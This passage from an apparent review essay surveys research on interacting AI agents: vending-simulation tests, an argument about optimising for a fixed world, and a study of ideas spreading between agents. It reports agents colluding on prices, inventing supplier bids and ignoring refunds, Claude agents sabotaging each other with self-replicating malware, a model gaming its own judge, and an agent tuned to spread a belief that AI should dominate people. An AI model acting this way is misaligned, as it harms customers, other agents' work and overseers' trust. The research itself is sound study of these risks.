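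The behaviour returned in later models, so removing one kind of training from one model was not a lasting fix. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion in an Arena test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

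The agents do influence each other within a game, since a cartel needs at least two members. But their inclination to cheat came at least partly from earlier training, and the tests did not update any weights. The Arena therefore shows how agents act on trained habits when they compete, but not that rivals make one another's policies worse through training.

### The argument against optimising for a fixed world

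*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of building AI leads to failures among deployed agents. Developers train on fixed text, use frozen reward models and measure progress on fixed tests, none of which respond to the system. After release, people, institutions and other algorithms do respond, so the system changes its own data, as in performative prediction, and performs differently in use than in tests.

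The main claim is that a policy that exploits a pattern in past data gives others a reason to change the behaviour behind it, so the more aggressively the policy exploits the pattern, the sooner the pattern disappears.

One of their examples is a city where AI booking systems make phantom restaurant reservations and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Suppose every booking at a 100-table restaurant used to bring a party. Booking agents then start to hold two tables for each party and drop one at the last moment. The restaurant learns that half of its bookings disappear, so it accepts 200. On average 100 parties still arrive, but the number varies. If each booking independently has an even chance of being kept, the restaurant averages about three parties turned away and about three empty tables a night, up from none.

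Both sides respond sensibly to accurate data and both end up worse off, which is mutual degradation. In this model, however, the damage is limited. If the agents hold three tables for each party and the restaurant again adjusts, it turns away an average of 3.3 parties a night instead of 2.8. That average never rises above 4, however many phantom bookings the agents make.

Adaptation does not always hurt the optimiser. The simulated sellers that learned together earned more than they would have under ordinary competition, at their buyers' expense. In Pong, a changing opponent did little harm. The argument that adaptation hurts the optimiser is strongest where each agent gains at the others' expense and all can respond.

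Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a developer can predict how others will respond to a system. They argue that no data exist on how people will react to an unreleased system, that people may also react to the prediction itself, and that there are too many combinations of responses to model. They add that even a perfect prediction would not give a company the right to impose the result on people who had no say. Small cases are more encouraging. In a market much simpler than a society, sellers avoided the false estimates that had kept prices high just by including their rival's price in their model.

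Trivedi and colleagues argue that designers cannot avoid the problem of interaction by building a single, well-aligned system, even if it would be easier to make safe than a crowd of interacting ones, because it will still work among people, institutions and other algorithms. They also argue that competition will reward cooperative systems only if partners deal with each other repeatedly and can recognise and punish one another, whereas AI systems often deal with others anonymously.

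They go too far in attributing the most important Goodhart effects to interaction between several actors. The model that Zhou trained to judge its own answers raised its score without getting more answers right, and no second learner was involved. Their proposal to test systems against partners that adapt is still useful. Luo and colleagues' mixed pairs are a modest version of such a test. The untrained partner learned from its memory during the game, and the trained agent still mostly followed the rule.

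Anderson describes an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) in which several Claude agents had to convert the same program into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down and sometimes escalated to increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. Each agent disrupted the others' work by trying to finish its own, so this was also mutual degradation. The experiment provides some support for the broader argument, although the experimenters had assigned goals that could not all succeed.

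### How far ideas spread

If agents readily adopted one another's goals, a single bad agent could corrupt a whole team. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for ideas that cause an agent to pass them on. They put six agents to work on a shared programming project and instructed one of them, which could only send messages, to spread an ideology. Another model repeatedly rewrote that agent's instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. At the end, a judge read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as converted only if the file clearly promoted the ideology.

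A love of whales spread more readily than harmful ideas. A belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Agents without a task or identity of their own were more susceptible. Agents with a brief warning in their instructions were almost immune.

The spread of the idea also depended on which agents could write to each other. When the first agent could write to everyone, it could convert the whole team by itself, so a high conversion rate does not prove that converted agents pass the idea on. In a second layout, the first agent could reach only one colleague, who would have to convert the rest. The idea sometimes spread beyond that colleague, but adoption was low. Most of the demonstrated influence was therefore one-way, from an agent with fixed instructions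 to its colleagues, although converted agents discussed the idea among themselves.

These results are evidence against the fear that bad goals already spread easily between agents, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but limited. The researchers had selected the instructions for the first layout, so other instructions might spread further. Warnings and message filters could also fail to stop a trait that passes through unrelated data, as in subliminal learning.

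The findings are weaker evidence against Trivedi and colleagues, because their argument is about agents that change when they are rewarded for changing. The programming project did not reward agents for loving whales. In Luo and colleagues' game, the instructions always included the rule against accepting without evidence, but the untrained agents abandoned it within six episodes because the feedback rewarded them for doing so.
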